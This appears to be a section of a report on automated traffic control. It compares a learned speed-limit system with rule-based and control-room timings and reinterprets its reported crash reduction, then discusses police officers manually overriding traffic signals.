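The researchers identified 546 unusual jams between January and June 2024, of which 337 also appeared in the control room's records. The learned program responded less than a minute after a jam began, on average, while the control room's record appeared after more than nine minutes. The rule-based program that previously controlled the signs typically took 2.15 minutes.

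The nine minutes is the time that passed before someone entered the incident in the database, not an approval time. An operator who received an alert could answer much sooner. Still, if the speed limits had stayed at 70 mph until staff logged the incident, drivers would have gone without a warning for about eight more minutes.

Some staff now use the software as an alarm. When the limits drop at an unusual time or place, they check the nearby cameras for an incident. The software has already lowered the limits by then, so the check does not delay the change.

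To measure accuracy, the researchers used cameras that track individual vehicles along about four miles of the road. They counted a warning as successful if a gantry showed 30 mph when traffic before the next gantry was slower than that. On 15 weekday mornings, the learned program gave 88.6% of the warnings it should have given, and the rule-based program, running in the background on the same traffic, would have given 74.4%. False warnings were rare for both (1.6% and 1.7%).

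When the researchers judged the learned program by the radar data it received as input, instead of by the cameras, its success rate appeared to be 98%. A control room that checks its software only against the software's own sensors could likewise overestimate how well it works and conclude that an operator has almost nothing left to correct.

#### Crashes before and after

The abstract reports that the speed-limit system reduced the crash rate by 26%. This figure needs some explanation, because the total number of crashes hardly changed:

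| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| When lowered limits were, or would have been, on display | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

Crashes fell by 14% when the system was active and rose by 12% when it wasn't. The 26% appears to be the sum of these two changes. If crashes would otherwise have risen equally in both conditions, the reduction was about 23% (0.86 / 1.12 ≈ 0.77). Traffic grew by 6.6%, so total crashes per vehicle fell slightly. Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier one, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month.

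These results are encouraging but preliminary, as the researchers say. The post-launch year began in June 2023, so the rule-based program set the limits for most of it. For the year before the launch, the researchers had to run old sensor data through the algorithm to estimate when it would have lowered the limits. The trial compared a road with automatic limits to the same road without them. Operators never approved the limits, so the trial can't show whether approval would have prevented more crashes or caused some by delaying the warnings.

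The same paper describes road trials of two other automatic speed limit systems. A Dutch system on 14 km of the A12 motorway resolved nearly 80% of moving jams when it was active, and early results from a trial in Edmonton, Canada, showed higher average speeds. These trials also support treating automatic control as a serious baseline. An operator who must approve every change would have to improve the results enough to make up for the time approval takes.

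### Police officers who take over traffic signals

Police officers sometimes switch a junction's signals to manual control and decide when each direction gets a green light. This completely overrides the automation, and researchers can measure its effect by counting the vehicles that get through.

Mahalel, Shiftan and Gur (1991) compared manual control by a police officer with an actuated signal, which uses detectors to adjust its green times to the traffic. When the junction was congested, the officer got more vehicles through in total than the signal did and achieved a better degree of saturation, which compares the traffic with the junction's capacity.

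The main reason was that officers used longer cycles. A cycle is the time it takes for every direction to have its turn. Each change of direction wastes a few seconds while one stream stops and the next starts moving. If a junction loses ten seconds per cycle, traffic can move for 80 seconds of a 90-second cycle, or 89% of the time, and for 170 seconds of a 180-second cycle, or 94% of the time, a gain of about 6%.

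Longer cycles don't always help. Mahalel and colleagues found that the flow of vehicles declined significantly the longer a light stayed green. In the example, if the average flow during green fell by more than about 6%, the longer cycle would let fewer vehicles through. The FHWA warns that the common practice of lengthening cycles rests partly on the assumption that flow stays constant and ignores the effect of cars leaving the through lanes to turn.

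The result also applies only to some overrides. The officer wasn't choosing which suggestions to accept, so there was little opportunity for automation bias, and no approval step delayed the signals. The officer did better than a 1991 signal controller in congestion. That gives no reason to expect an officer to do better at a quiet junction, where long cycles would mostly make drivers wait at red lights needlessly.

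Mahalel and colleagues argued that engineers could program the officers' strategy into the automatic controller. If an override keeps helping for the same reason, it can be made a rule, as San Diego's concern about schools was. Once the controller uses long cycles in congestion, an officer who takes over needs some other advantage to improve on it, such as seeing that the road beyond the junction is blocked.
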